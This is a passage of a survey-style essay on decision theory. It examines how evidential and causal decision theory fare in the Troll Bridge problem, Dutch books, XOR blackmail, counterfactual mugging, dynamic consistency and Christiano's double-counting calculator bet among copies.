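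He conceded part of this after a long exchange with one reader. A player who has separate evidence that only poor players make a certain move can reasonably worry about what making it would reveal. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks bad solely because it would lead to bad play afterwards. He still thinks the agent with probabilities is reasoning in a circle, because it had no earlier reason to think that crossing was foolish.

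Another reader objected that an agent with logical uncertainty doesn't need a proof that the bridge is safe, only a good enough chance that it is. Demski answered that such an agent must still accept a proof once it has found one, and the proof against crossing is short. One technical difficulty is that the ordinary form of Löb's theorem concerns everything a system could ever prove, whereas an agent with limited time acts on the proofs it has found. Demski maintains that it is enough for the agent to accept the proofs it has found and eventually find this one.

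The agent might also decide to stop thinking before it finds the proof. Demski doubts that this would work in general. The proof is so short that the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. If it wrongly judged some line of thought to be harmful, it could not discover the error.

### Looking for a profitable bet

An agent that stays gets 0 utils when it could have had 10. If a util is worth a dollar and the agent faces the bridge 1,000 times and stays each time, it forgoes $10,000 but never has less money than it started with. A Dutch book requires a bookie to take money from the agent, which doesn't happen here.

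A conditional bet against the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up makes the bookie no money, because the agent stays. The agent would pay almost $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge blows up and is called off if the agent stays, so a bookie who trusts the axioms could sell it this ticket for $0.99. When the agent stays, the bookie has to refund the $0.99.

Suppose the bookie also offers the agent $11 to cross. The agent would now gain $1 even if the bridge blew up, so it crosses. But step 2 of the proof now fails. If the agent had proved that the bridge would blow up, it would still cross because crossing looks better, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The agent no longer has a proof that the bridge will blow up and won't pay $0.99 for the ticket, so the bookie has paid $11 without selling it. If the bookie offers less than $10, the proof still works and the agent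 stays. The bookie therefore can't get the agent to cross while the agent still believes the proof.

Random exploration doesn't help the bookie either. If the troll punishes exploration, the agent crosses only when it explores, and every crossing ends in an explosion. The tickets therefore pay out, so the agent priced them correctly.

So refunds protect the agent at the bridge as they protected the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem. In both cases, an EDT agent can be wrong forever about an act it doesn't take, and nobody can make money by betting against the agent.

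An agent that found the proof and ignored it could be made to lose money whether it crosses or stays. Suppose it has proved that crossing leads to an explosion, gives crossing a probability of 0.5, and still prices the called-off ticket at $0.10. The bookie buys that ticket from the agent, then pays $0.45 for a second ticket that pays $0.90 if the agent stays. The $0.45 price is fair by the agent's probabilities.

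| | Called-off ticket on an explosion | Ticket on staying | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses, bridge blows up | −$0.90 | +$0.45 | −$0.45 |
| Stays | $0 | −$0.45 | −$0.45 |

The agent has ruled out a safe crossing, so it loses in every remaining case. The bookie can again keep the stakes too small to affect the agent's choice.

Demski has a related objection to solving Troll Bridge by weakening the link between what an agent proves and what it believes. In one variant of the logical inductor, a cap on the size of traders' bets stops a proof from moving the price all the way, which can block the argument. But strengthening the link again would make the agent's beliefs harder to exploit and its decisions worse. He would like a solution in which the agent still gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved.

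### Counterfactuals that match without being calculated

An agent that uses counterfactual expectations instead of conditional ones can cross the bridge, because its expectation for crossing can stay high even if it proves that it will get −10 if it crosses. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* named logical counterfactuals as a promising direction in 2015, but nobody knew how to specify which ones were correct.

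Eisenstat thought this was asking too much. Probability theory gives rules for keeping beliefs coherent but no single correct set of starting beliefs, and he proposed treating counterfactuals the same way. In the most permissive version, the main rule is that when an agent believes A would happen if it did B, and it then does B, A must happen. Its beliefs about acts it doesn't take are almost unrestricted, so it can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and expect that it would have done worse by taking only one.

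Demski rejects this version because of the certificate argument, in which a bookie can exploit any gap between the counterfactual and conditional expectations of an act that the agent might take. Eisenstat came to agree. But making the two expectations equal seems to bring back EDT, which fails in the Troll Bridge problem.

In his 2021 proposal, Demski keeps the two expectations equal but doesn't let the agent calculate one from the other. Suppose an agent has a counterfactual expectation of +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and chooses by these. Its conditional expectations happen to be the same. Now try to run the proof:

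1. Suppose the agent can prove that if it crosses, it gets −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation doesn't have to fall, so it may still cross because it expects +10.
3. This is a good reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the agent gets +10.

The agent therefore can't show that the statement would be true if provable, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without the proof, its conditional expectation never falls to −10. The two expectations would differ only in a situation that doesn't arise, so they are equal and the bookie has no certificate to sell.

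The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses while its counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski replies that the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT recommends. Since EDT recommends staying, nobody could cross safely, and staying would no longer be a mistake.

A commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer. Suppose the agent draws its counterfactuals from a separate system of reasoning, and the troll blows up the bridge if that system is inconsistent. If the system is as strong as ordinary arithmetic, the whole proof can be repeated inside it. Demski plans to make the system so weak that it doesn't have to respect logic, but he called the objection a serious concern. If the agent came to rely on something like arithmetic for its counterfactuals, it could start refusing to cross again. He aims only to make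 crossing permissible for a rational agent, not to show that staying is irrational.

### Getting the two expectations to agree

The proposal also needs a way to keep the two expectations equal. Demski hoped the agent could learn this equality from experience, and tested the idea on Newcomb's problem with the same stakes as before and a predictor who is never wrong. If the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, a trader who holds the contents of the boxes fixed again values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. A second trader, who lets the contents vary with the act, values one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $1, and is always right about the act the agent takes.

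The second trader can fail to get rich if the first has more money and sets the prices. Suppose the second trader buys a share in the one-boxing payoff for $5 and sells a share in the two-boxing payoff for $6. If the agent one-boxes and finds $10, the market's estimate of what two-boxing would have paid is $11. If the agent two-boxes and gets $1, the market's estimate of what one-boxing would have paid is $0. The second trader breaks even in both cases.

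| | One-boxing share | Two-boxing share | Total | Total if bets on the other act are called off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | +$5 | −$5 | $0 | +$5 |
| Agent two-boxes | −$5 | +$5 | $0 | +$5 |

The second trader's loss on the act that the agent didn't take cancels its gain on the other act, so market prices may never reflect that one-boxing pays better. Demski couldn't rule out a cleverer strategy that would make a profit. Called-off bets would solve the problem, because the second trader would then gain $5 either way.

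But ordinary called-off bets reintroduce the Troll Bridge problem. A trader can build a called-off bet on an explosion from two other bets, one that the agent crosses and the bridge blows up, and one that the agent stays. If there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, the prices of these two bets force the probability of an explosion, conditional on crossing, to 1. Demski therefore wants a contract that traders can't split into separate bets. A trader who tried to raise its price because of the proof would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up, which never happens. The refunds that let a rich trader maintain a false price in the five-and-ten problem would here stop a bad proof from changing the price of crossing.

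This means giving up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, even for acts with a probability above zero. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule to give every act a nonzero probability. Demski thinks the rule would do no harm here, since an agent that crossed might have done so because of the contract's price. In the comments he admitted that his sketch of the contract "sounds like a huge hack".

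Demski wrote in 2021 that he had not constructed such a solution. He listed the missing pieces, including the extra rules that counterfactuals should obey and a proof that agents would learn the right ones. Readers have since asked whether anyone has worked out the mathematics, but apparently no one has answered. One commenter described a theory of logical counterfactuals meant to let an agent cross the bridge and avoid the certificate, but said it was not fully formalised and had no account of learning. Demski and colleagues sketched results in 2025, but these concern a different problem involving Löb's theorem. Agents that act only on proofs have trouble showing that their future selves will be trustworthy.

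## Blackmail and predictors that respond to the agent's policy

No bookie can make a lone EDT agent with consistent probabilities lose for certain if the agent's payoffs depend only on what it does. But a predictor can respond to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The agent's payoffs then depend on its policy, meaning what it would do in each situation it might face. EDT ranks acts rather than policies, so the act that looks best after an observation can belong to a policy that had a low expected payoff before it.

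### A letter about a scandal

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who predicts the agent perfectly finds out whether there will be a scandal, then sends the agent a letter if exactly one of two things is true: there will be a scandal, or the agent would pay $100 million on receiving the letter. The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. Philosophers now call this XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or".

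Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying is better news, so the EDT agent pays.

Judged before any letter arrives, a policy of paying loses $99.6 million more on average than a policy of refusing. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million with probability 0.996 and $150 million with probability 0.004, an average of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only if there is a scandal, and loses an average of $0.6 million.

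Paying does nothing to prevent scandals. Out of 1,000 agents that pay and 1,000 that refuse, about four in each group will have one. A defender of EDT could reply that, among agents that get the letter, those that pay lose $50 million less than those that refuse. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem use a similar argument, but it is weaker here because the only refusers that get letters are the four with scandals, while the 996 payers without scandals all get letters and pay. A CDT agent holds fixed whether there is a scandal, so it refuses.

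The tickle defence doesn't help, because the agent's beliefs and desires have no connection with the scandal. The agent's decision is connected with the scandal through the researcher's rule for sending letters, which depends on what the agent finally decides. Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon the smoking case, which EDT can handle with a tickle defence, and use dilemmas that this defence can't address.

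### A letter about two digits of pi

We can replace the scandal with a mathematical fact that nobody has yet computed. Suppose the agent will owe $150 if two particular digits of pi, far beyond the known ones, are both 0. It gives this a probability of 0.01. A letter-writer computes the digits and, if exactly one of the following is true, sends the agent a letter asking for $100: both digits are 0, or the agent would pay if it received the letter.

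| | Agent that would pay | Agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both digits are 0 (probability 0.01) | No letter, loses $150 | Letter, loses $150 |
| Not both 0 (probability 0.99) | Letter, loses $100 | No letter, loses $0 |
| Average loss | $100.50 | $1.50 |

After the letter arrives, the EDT agent compares losing $100 with losing $150, and pays. Its policy costs it $99 on average.

The writer doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If the writer's predictions are right 99% of the time, a mistaken prediction and both digits being 0 each have a prior probability of 1%, so an agent that gets the letter and refuses should consider them equally likely. Refusing costs $75 on average. The agent won't pay $100, but it will pay up to slightly less than $75.

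Now suppose the agent can look up both digits for free before it decides. If it looks, it will refuse to pay whatever it sees, because paying would give it no more evidence about the digits (assuming it allows the writer some tiny chance of error). The writer foresees this, so looking is evidence that both digits are 0. The agent expects to lose $150 if it looks and $100 if it pays without looking, so under EDT it should not look. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) notes in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that the standard forms of both EDT and CDT can forbid an agent from taking free evidence when taking it is itself a sign of something.

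The agent loses to the writer in expectation but not with certainty, since the writer collects nothing if both digits are 0. The agent never gains from the writer, so the arrangement looks like a weak Dutch book if paying for nothing counts as a bet. But the writer is not a fair bookie, because it has to compute the digits before the agent can in order to follow the rule for sending letters.

### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

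The EDT agent pays in XOR blackmail, though its earlier self would have wanted it to refuse. It also goes against what its earlier self would have wanted in counterfactual mugging, which *Embedded Agency* credits to Nesov (2009), by refusing to pay. The usual version uses a coin toss, while the version with a logical coin uses the parity of a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, a predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd.

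Before anyone computes the digit, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Then the digit turns out to be odd, and the agent checks the calculation. Given that the digit is odd, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the EDT agent refuses. A CDT agent refuses too.

An agent that refuses to pay never ends up with less money than it started with. On average it gets $4,950 less than an agent that pays, but it does $100 better if the digit is odd. This case is therefore even further from a Dutch book than the letter is.

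*Embedded Agency* describes an equivalent game in which the agent does lose money. Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability and may show it to Bob. She then loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that the card is High. If her card is Low, showing it reduces her loss to zero, so she shows it. But Bob can foresee this, so when she hides a card, he knows it is High and she loses $1. Her average loss is $0.50, whereas if she had always hidden her card, p would have been 0.5 and she would have lost $0.25 each time.

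Replacing the coin with a digit makes the case for paying harder to state. With a coin, the agent can justify paying on the grounds that the coin could have landed the other way. Once it has proved that the digit is odd, it can't say the same of the digit, because an even digit would be a contradiction, even if the agent hadn't noticed this earlier. The figure of $4,950 also depends on when the agent fixes its policy. An agent that had already computed the digit when it first considered the problem would have assigned "odd" a probability of 1 and valued a policy of paying at −$100.

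An EDT agent might still pay if its only evidence about the digit is what the predictor tells it. Suppose that when the digit is even, the predictor runs a copy of the agent and tells the copy that the digit is odd. Exactly one agent hears "odd" whether the digit is odd or even, so hearing it leaves the probability that the digit is odd at 0.5. If the copy cares about the original's money, paying is again worth $4,950. An agent that correctly computes that the digit is odd can rule out being the copy, because a copy that did the same calculation would find an even digit.

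### Selling a commitment and then a release

An agent that disagrees with its later self looks like an easy target for a bookie. Suppose that, before anyone knows the digit, the bookie offers to bind the agent to pay the $100 if the digit is odd, and charges $10 for this. Being bound seems to be worth $4,950, so the agent accepts. If the digit turns out to be odd, the bookie offers to release the agent for $5. Losing $5 is better than losing $100, so the agent accepts again. The predictor foresees this, so it pays no reward if the digit is even.

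| | Buys commitment, no release on offer | Buys commitment, would buy release | Declines commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit is even | +$9,990 | −$10 | $0 |
| Digit is odd | −$110 | −$15 | $0 |
| Average | +$4,940 | −$12.50 | $0 |

An agent that doesn't look ahead expects the first column and gets the second. It loses the $10 fee in every case, and another $5 if the digit is odd. The bookie doesn't need to know the digit before the agent does.

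An agent that foresees the release knows that the commitment won't hold. It compares the second column with the third and declines. A bookie that keeps the release secret is relying on information that the agent lacks. Demski trapped a CDT agent that looks ahead by making the second offer whether or not the agent had accepted the first. That method fails here because an agent that never bound itself has no reason to pay for a release.

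If the commitment is permanent, looking ahead has the opposite effect, and the agent willingly pays the $10. This leaves it $10 poorer in every case than an agent that would have paid the $100 without being bound. *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice* (Huttegger and Rothfus, 2021) describes this as a typical danger for agents whose preferences will foreseeably reverse.

In the case of the two digits, an EDT agent that expects the letter-writer to charge it an average of $99 will pay $10 for a permanent commitment to refuse. Whatever the digits are, it ends up with $10 less than it started with, though it could have kept its money by declining the commitment and then refusing to pay. The CDT buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example loses his $0.20 on Monday in the same way, but the bookie here depends on a letter-writer who knows more mathematics than the agent.

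Threats can have the same effect without anyone knowing the digits early. Suppose a predictor offers the agent $1 if a digit is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor fines the agent $100 for being disposed to take the dollar. The EDT agent would take it, so it faces an average loss of $49.50 and will pay $10 to escape. The $10 is a certain loss, but the agent pays it to avoid a penalty that someone else imposed. If the agent could decline to take part at no cost, it would, and the bookie would get nothing.

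*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a case of ordinary blackmail, in which a researcher plants a virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The researcher does this only when sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is in place, both EDT and CDT recommend paying. This is not a Dutch book either, because the agent can't avoid a loss by refusing, as it could with a bet.

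Some philosophers excuse losses that happen only because an agent can't bind itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) used this defence for cases in which standard decision theory leads such agents into disastrous sequences of choices. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues that the defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

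### When a plan stops looking best

An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan it finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable at every later point it reaches by following the plan. In 2020 Rothfus proved that if an agent ranks plans by their news value, as EDT ranks acts, then making a choice never by itself changes its ranking, because the value of the plan already included the news that the agent would make that choice. Rothfus also proved that the ranking can change when the agent learns something about the world, such as a digit of pi or the arrival of a letter.

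This happens in Newcomb's problem if the agent sees inside the opaque box before choosing. With $1 and $10 at stake, as before, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, planning to take one box whatever it sees is worth $9, and planning to take both is worth $2. After looking, the agent gets $1 more by taking both, whether the opaque box is full or empty. The plan to take one box was valuable because it was evidence that the agent would see a full box, but now the agent already knows whether the box is full.

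For the negative result, Rothfus treats a plan as a claim that one of its possible outcomes will occur. Huttegger and Rothfus propose evaluating each part of the plan separately, assuming that its condition is in fact true. "If the box is full, take both" is then worth $11, while "if the box is full, take one" is worth $10. Taking both is also better if the box is empty. The value of the plan is the sum of the values of its parts. Huttegger and Rothfus prove that an agent that ranks plans this way is dynamically consistent.

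The agent now prefers from the start to take both boxes, and it will usually find the opaque one empty. It also plans to refuse in counterfactual mugging and to pay when the letter arrives. Its preferences no longer reverse, but it still makes the same choices after each observation and earns no more money.

CDT can be inconsistent even when the agent learns nothing about the world between choices. Ahmed gives the example of Newcomb Insurance in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The clear box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before seeing the contents, the agent must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

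| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Value under EDT if the predictor is never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 | −$25 |

Under EDT, taking one box and betting "right" is best both as a plan and at each step. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz works out that his preferred version of CDT recommends the same two acts if the agent chooses them one at a time. But the agent then knows that taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have earned it $50 more. If it had to choose a whole plan at once, it could not settle on taking one box and betting "right".

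Schwarz doesn't think this is a flaw. He argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like those of someone else. A defender of EDT could say the same about counterfactual mugging. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds that the power to bind oneself can even be harmful. If Newcomb Insurance also lets the agent toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, a CDT agent that chooses a whole plan will toss it and bet that the prediction was wrong, getting $75 on average, while one that chooses one step at a time gets $125.

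Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, takes the opposite view of such cases. CDT ignores the evidence an act provides when the agent is choosing whether to perform it, but uses this evidence in later decisions. Ahmed argues that this can lead to a guaranteed loss and that CDT is therefore wrong.

The charges of inconsistency against EDT and CDT rest on certain assumptions about what the agent believes. Rothfus shows in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) that under those assumptions, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is also dynamically inconsistent. An opponent of EDT who relies on its reversals must therefore give up one of the postulates or reject the assumptions.

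### A money pump that runs on predictions

Ahmed's 2014 book also discusses Frank Arntzenius's money pump against EDT. Mary must bet on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, while a bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose.

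If the bettor hears that she will win her bet, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a bet on the Yankees pays $1. If she hears that she will lose, she loses $1 by betting on the Red Sox and $2 by betting on the Yankees. EDT tells her to bet on the Red Sox either way, so she loses an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 per game. Without the predictions, she would have bet on the Yankees and won an average of $0.70, so she should be willing to pay up to $1.40 per game not to hear them. The bets could also be on digits of pi, with the Red Sox winning whenever the next digit is 0.

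Ahmed replies that the long-run record stops being relevant once Mary has more specific information. He compares her to someone who has had dizzy spells and is considering a check-up. People who have check-ups are ill more often than people who don't, but this is no reason for a person with symptoms to skip one. The comparison is imperfect, because the dizzy spells don't depend on whether the patient sees a doctor, while the prediction Mary hears depends on how she will bet.

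Whether or not the reply works, Mary loses only on average, since she wins $2 whenever the Red Sox win. She also has to bet on every game. If she could sit one out, she would do so whenever she heard she was going to lose. Isaacs and Levinstein find it odd that the predictor foresees whether bets will win, and that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies.

They also discuss a case from Ian Wells (2019) in which an EDT agent is certain to finish with less money than a CDT agent. The two agents must have different credences about what they will do, so they don't face the same decision problem. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes another series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, but warns that for almost any two theories, someone can find a case where one does better on average.

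### Paying to make bad news less bad

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news. They prefer their own example of John, who pays to make a warning light less informative about whether his captors will torture him. Only John has to predict what he will do. He also tampers with the signal directly, whereas the agent in XOR blackmail only responds to it.

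They explain his mistake with an analogy. Suppose a company warns its customers the day before each migraine, and for an extra fee will also send false warnings. Each warning then becomes less worrying, but customers who pay the fee have just as many migraines. EDT would not recommend paying for future false warnings. But customers who have just received a warning would be glad to learn that they had paid for false ones. John can't remember whether he has already been through a round, so paying now gives him evidence that he paid earlier and that the red light he sees may mean nothing.

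On the rival view that blocks this reasoning, John learns only that he sees red at least once. The probability of this is 0.59 whether or not he pays. His probability of torture is then about 0.84 in both cases, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by adding a second coin toss to decide which light is bright and which is dim. No two of John's experiences are now alike, so the rival view gives the same answer as the others. When he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. That difference of about three percentage points is easily worth a dollar or two to someone facing torture.

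The argument that one-boxers end up richer now counts against EDT. The captors torture half of the people in John's position whether or not they pay, and those who pay are also $1.09 poorer on average. The loss is still not certain, because both lights are green with probability 0.41, in which case John pays nothing.

Ahmed would not call this behaving like an ostrich. He reserves that description for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes one think everything is fine, and EDT doesn't recommend that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think John's payment is foolish. For readers who consider memory loss itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing John's two rounds with twins who are sure they will make the same choices.

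## A faulty calculator and many copies

The proof that no bookie can make a lone EDT agent lose for certain doesn't cover an agent that has copies and counts their winnings along with its own. Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* describes such an agent accepting a bet on a mathematical statement, though it would refuse the same bet if it were alone.

### The calculator bet

Let X be the statement that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, meaning that some perfect square leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The agent can't work this out in its head, so it gives X a probability of 0.5. It has a calculator that is right 99% of the time and corrupts the answer at random the other 1%. The calculator shows "true". A bookie then offers the agent a bet that pays $1 if X is true and costs $1,000 if X is false.

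A lone agent updates its probability for X to 0.99. The bet is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01, so the agent refuses it. It would risk at most $99 to win $1.

Christiano gets a different answer by making four assumptions:

- The agent cares about the total winnings of all its copies, and doesn't mind which of them wins.
- The universe is so big that many copies of the agent face exactly this decision.
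- The agent handles uncertainty about mathematics in the same way as any other uncertainty.
- The agent first updates on what it has observed, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act.

The second assumption is less strange than it sounds. In a popular interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a random event occurs in its own branch of the universe, and copies of the agent in different branches see different results.

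Suppose there are N copies, each with its own calculator. X is either true for all of them or false for all of them, but their calculators go wrong independently. If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true". If X is false, only 0.01N do. The agent takes the decisions of the copies who saw "true" to match its own, so if it accepts the bet, they all accept. They win $0.99N in total if X is true and lose 0.01N × $1,000 = $10N if it is false. The agent has already updated to 0.99, so it calculates:

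E(total | accept) = 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ +$0.88N

Refusing is worth nothing, so it accepts. But before anyone looked at a calculator, the same policy was worth:

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N

One commenter on Christiano's post objected that EDT can't evaluate this agent's options, because the agent's utility is spread over different possible worlds and EDT needs a utility for each outcome. Another pointed out that the copies live on distant planets in one universe, so their total winnings belong to a single outcome.

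### Counting the display twice

To find the worst terms the agent would accept, let L be the amount each copy loses if X is false. The agent breaks even when

0.99 × 0.99 = 0.01 × 0.01 × L

which gives L = $9,801. The agent is therefore betting at odds of 0.99² to 0.01², as though X had a probability of 99.99%. By the prior probabilities, the break-even point is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 × 0.01 × L, or L = $99, the same as for a lone agent.

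The calculator's display affects the result twice. It raises the agent's probability for X from 0.5 to 0.99, which makes the odds 99 to 1. Then the agent counts 99 times as many copies if X is true as if X is false when it adds up the winnings. Either step alone would give the right odds, but together they give 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1.

Suppose 10,000 copies face 1,000 statements like X, half of them true, and bookies offer the $1,000 bet to every copy whose calculator shows "true". For each true statement, 9,900 copies win $1. For each false one, 100 copies lose $1,000. The copies win 99% of their 5 million bets, so each copy is right to be 99% confident of winning its own bet. Yet together they lose about $45 million, or $9.01 per bet. The agent treats 0.99 as the share of statements that are true, when only half are. The larger number of copies betting on each true statement already accounts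 for the difference between 50% and 99%.

A CDT agent with the same concern for its copies refuses the bet. It treats their decisions as fixed, so it calculates that accepting would lower the total by $9.01 on average. A commenter asked whether the problem extends beyond EDT to agents that update and then use logical counterfactuals to work out what all their copies would do. The reply was that it counts against updating in every non-causal decision theory.

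The calculator bet is not yet a Dutch book, because the loss is only an expected loss under the agent's prior probabilities. If X is true, the copies finish $0.99N ahead and none loses anything, and the agent hadn't ruled this out when it accepted. The bookie is fair, since each copy sees the same display as the bookie it deals with. To make the loss certain, a bookie would have to add an earlier bet that loses money if X is true. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2017) combines bets made at different times in a similar way.

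### Whether the second count is legitimate

Some readers think the agent should take the bet. One commenter argued that the number of copies who bet along with the agent is a genuine part of what follows from its decision, so the agent is right to count them. The commenter compared the bet with a version in which every copy bets on whatever its own calculator shows. A copy that sees "false" then wins $1 if X is false and loses $1,000 if X is true. With 10,000 copies and the same stakes as before, the totals are:

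| | Only copies who saw "true" bet | Every copy bets on its own display |
|---|---|---|
| X is true | +$9,900 | −$90,100 |
| X is false | −$100,000 | −$90,100 |
| Average if P(X) = 0.5 | −$45,050 | −$90,100 |
| Average if P(X) = 0.99 | +$8,801 | −$90,100 |

When only the copies who saw "true" bet, nobody loses if X is true, which the commenter considered a real improvement. But nobody wins if X is false, either. The average loss under the prior probabilities falls by exactly half, because half as many copies bet on average and each bet is as bad as before.

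DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) gives a defence that doesn't depend on these totals. "Anthropic" updating means treating facts about which observer one is as evidence about the world. An agent that could commit before looking at the calculator would commit to refusing the bet, and DiGiovanni thinks it should. But an agent that has already looked without committing should use what it now believes. It has evidence that X is true and reason to think that other copies will decide as it does, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to ignore either. The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging, where an agent should commit to paying if it can do so in advance, but needn't pay if it first hears of the problem when the predictor asks for the money.

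DiGiovanni argues that even if the policy looks bad in advance, this doesn't matter to an agent that can no longer choose in advance. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks a good choice must belong to a policy that looked good under the prior probabilities, and DiGiovanni accepts that the disagreement may be basic.

A critic compared the agent to someone mixing purple paint. One recipe adds the red before the blue, and another adds it after. Either works, but someone who finds both convincing and adds red twice will not get purple. The critic argued that an agent can likewise account for the number of copies in its probabilities or in its utilities, but not in both. DiGiovanni replied that the comparison assumes updating and EDT have the same purpose. Updating is meant to give accurate beliefs, and EDT is meant to choose well given those beliefs. Neither is meant to produce the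 betting odds that looked best in advance.

DiGiovanni also points out that the double count depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that wants money only for itself doesn't add up its copies' winnings, so with a probability of 0.99 for X, it bets at the sensible odds of 99 to 1. If it had kept its probability at 0.5, it would refuse to risk more than $1 to win $1 and would gain nothing from the calculator. Not updating is therefore a good solution for an agent that cares about all its copies equally, but not for a selfish one. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre that an agent's confidence in a mathematical statement should depend on how much it cares about others. Christiano finds this less odd, because he regards updating as a description of how EDT weighs bets and would have the agent choose by its prior probabilities.

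Whether the agent should reach 0.99 in the first place depends on how it treats the fact that it is one of the copies who saw "true". In a universe this large, some copies will see "true" whether or not X is true, so the existence of such a copy is no evidence about X. DiGiovanni compares three rules for updating on facts of this kind:

- Under the self-indication assumption, the agent weights each possible world by how many observers in it share the agent's observations. The weights are 0.99N and 0.01N, so the probability of X rises to 0.99.
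- Under the self-sampling assumption in its broad form, the agent uses the share of all observers who have its observations. This also gives 0.99.
- Under the self-sampling assumption in its narrowest form, the agent only rules out worlds where nobody has its observations. This rules out neither possibility, so the probability of X stays at 0.5.

An EDT agent that follows the narrowest rule refuses the bet. If the agent is alone, no other copy could have seen "true", so the same rule takes its probability to 0.99 and it still bets at 99 to 1. DiGiovanni thinks there are good reasons unrelated to betting for the other two rules, and that the bet alone doesn't show they are wrong.

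The dispute was still going on in 2026. *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* argued that the agent's behaviour looks like an accounting error it could surely avoid, and that the error arises in very ordinary situations. One respondent did not find the behaviour obviously problematic, or clearly worse than choosing by the prior probabilities.

### Copies who saw the opposite answer

Another objection is that the agent counts too few copies. The copies that saw "false" reason the same way from the opposite evidence. If the agent believes their decisions also match its own, it should count their winnings too.

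This works if bookies offer those copies the opposite bet. Accepting then means every copy bets on its own display, as in the last column of the table. With 10,000 copies, 9,900 win and 100 lose whether X is true or false, so the agent's probability for X no longer matters. The agent breaks even when 9,900 × 1 = 100 × L, or L = $99, so it bets at 99 to 1 even though it has updated.

Christiano left out copies with other observations because he thought they wouldn't change the result. He is right if bookies everywhere approach only the copies who saw "true". The other copies then have no decision to make, so the double count remains. But if some bookies approach only copies who saw "false", the agent has to count those copies too.

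The result also depends on the calculators going wrong independently. If the same fault affected them all, every copy would see the same display, so if one saw "true", all N would, whether X was true or false. Accepting would then be worth 0.99 × $N − 0.01 × $1,000N = −$9.01N, and the agent would refuse. A commenter on Christiano's post similarly noted that the split between the two groups depends on what kind of multiverse the copies live in and what causes the errors.

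Another commenter considered identical copies of a program trained on their total winnings, where each round offers the losing bet only to the copies that saw "true" or only to those that saw "false". The commenter suggested that the copies would learn to take the bet, because more of them would be rewarded for winning than penalised for losing.

Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, had earlier posed a problem about a calculator that is right 99% of the time. Someone taking a test has to answer whether Q, a number given by a complicated formula, is even. The calculator shows "even", so the person writes "even". A powerful and trustworthy being then lets the person choose what to write on the test sheet in the case where the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula.

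Writing "odd" on the other sheet makes each answer match its own calculator, which gives a 99% chance of being right before anyone uses the calculator. Writing "even" there is tempting because the person is 99% sure that Q is even, but then the answer is "even" whatever the calculator shows, and the policy has only a 50% chance of being right beforehand. Nesov used the problem to ask how knowledge from a calculator differs from knowledge from one's own reasoning.

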